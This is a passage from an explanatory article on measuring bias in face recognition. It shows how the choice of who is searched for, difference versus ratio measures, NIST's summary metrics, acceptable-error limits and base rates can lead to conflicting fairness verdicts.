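| White women | 8% | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 4% | 69% | 29% |

The laboratory concluded that the choice of people to search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm does. With the same software, changing that choice moves white men from the smallest share of wrong matches to the largest. The algorithm's own bias is still visible in the last column, where Black women's share of wrong matches is about nine times their share of arrests, and white men's is less than half of theirs. Someone who counted only the people wrongly matched would find white men the largest group and might decide that the software was biased against them.

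### When the measures disagree

People who see the same full set of error rates can still disagree about which system is more biased, depending on whether they subtract one rate from the other or divide them. In the police database test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 cut the gap in false matches between Black and white people from 39 percentage points to 5.5, which makes the stricter setting look fairer. But the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rose from 4.4 to about 140, which makes it look much less fair. The difference is closer to the number of people harmed, while the ratio is more sensitive to unequal treatment when errors are rare.

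NIST publishes five summary measures of the spread in false matches. Two imaginary algorithms, each tested on three groups, show how they can conflict:

| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| False matches per million, by group | 1, 10, 10 | 2, 2, 16 |
| Worst rate ÷ best rate | 10 | 8 |
| Worst rate ÷ average rate | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Worst rate ÷ geometric mean | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Average distance from the geometric mean, in powers of ten | 0.44 | 0.40 |

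The geometric mean is the cube root of the three rates multiplied together, which stops one very high rate from dominating. The first and fourth measures make A look worse, and the second and third make B look worse. The fifth, the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, agrees with the second and third. The measures disagree because they give different weight to A doing unusually well on one group and B doing unusually badly on one. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports that research on real systems by the testing company Fime and academic partners also found no single fairness metric reliable.

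Official verdicts also depend on how many errors people are prepared to accept. The National Physical Laboratory treated a significant gap in the live system as a concern only if the worst-affected group had more than one false alert per 1,000 people, a limit based on police guidance. At a threshold of 50 and with a watchlist of 18,000 faces, it expected 2.7 false alerts per 1,000 Black women, which is over the limit. With 1,800 faces, it expected 0.27 per 1,000, so it judged the software equitable. The shorter list reduces everyone's risk by the same factor, so Black women's risk relative to other people's does not change.

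Some measures conflict for mathematical reasons that no engineer can remove. Suppose a live system recognises 90% of people on its watchlist and raises a false alert for 0.1% of everyone else, in both of two groups. The groups differ only in how many of their members the police are looking for:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who walk past | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| On the watchlist | 1,000 | 100 |
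| Correct alerts | 900 | 90 |
| False alerts | 99 | 100 |
| Share of alerts that are wrong | 10% | 53% |

The system has the same error rates for both groups, but most of its alerts for group B are wrong, compared with few of those for group A. An officer who saw only the alerts would reasonably think that the system worked badly for group B. To make the last row equal while still recognising 90% of wanted people in both groups, the police would have to cut group B's false-alert rate to about a tenth of group A's. An innocent member of group A would then be about ten times as likely to be stopped by mistake as an innocent member of group B.
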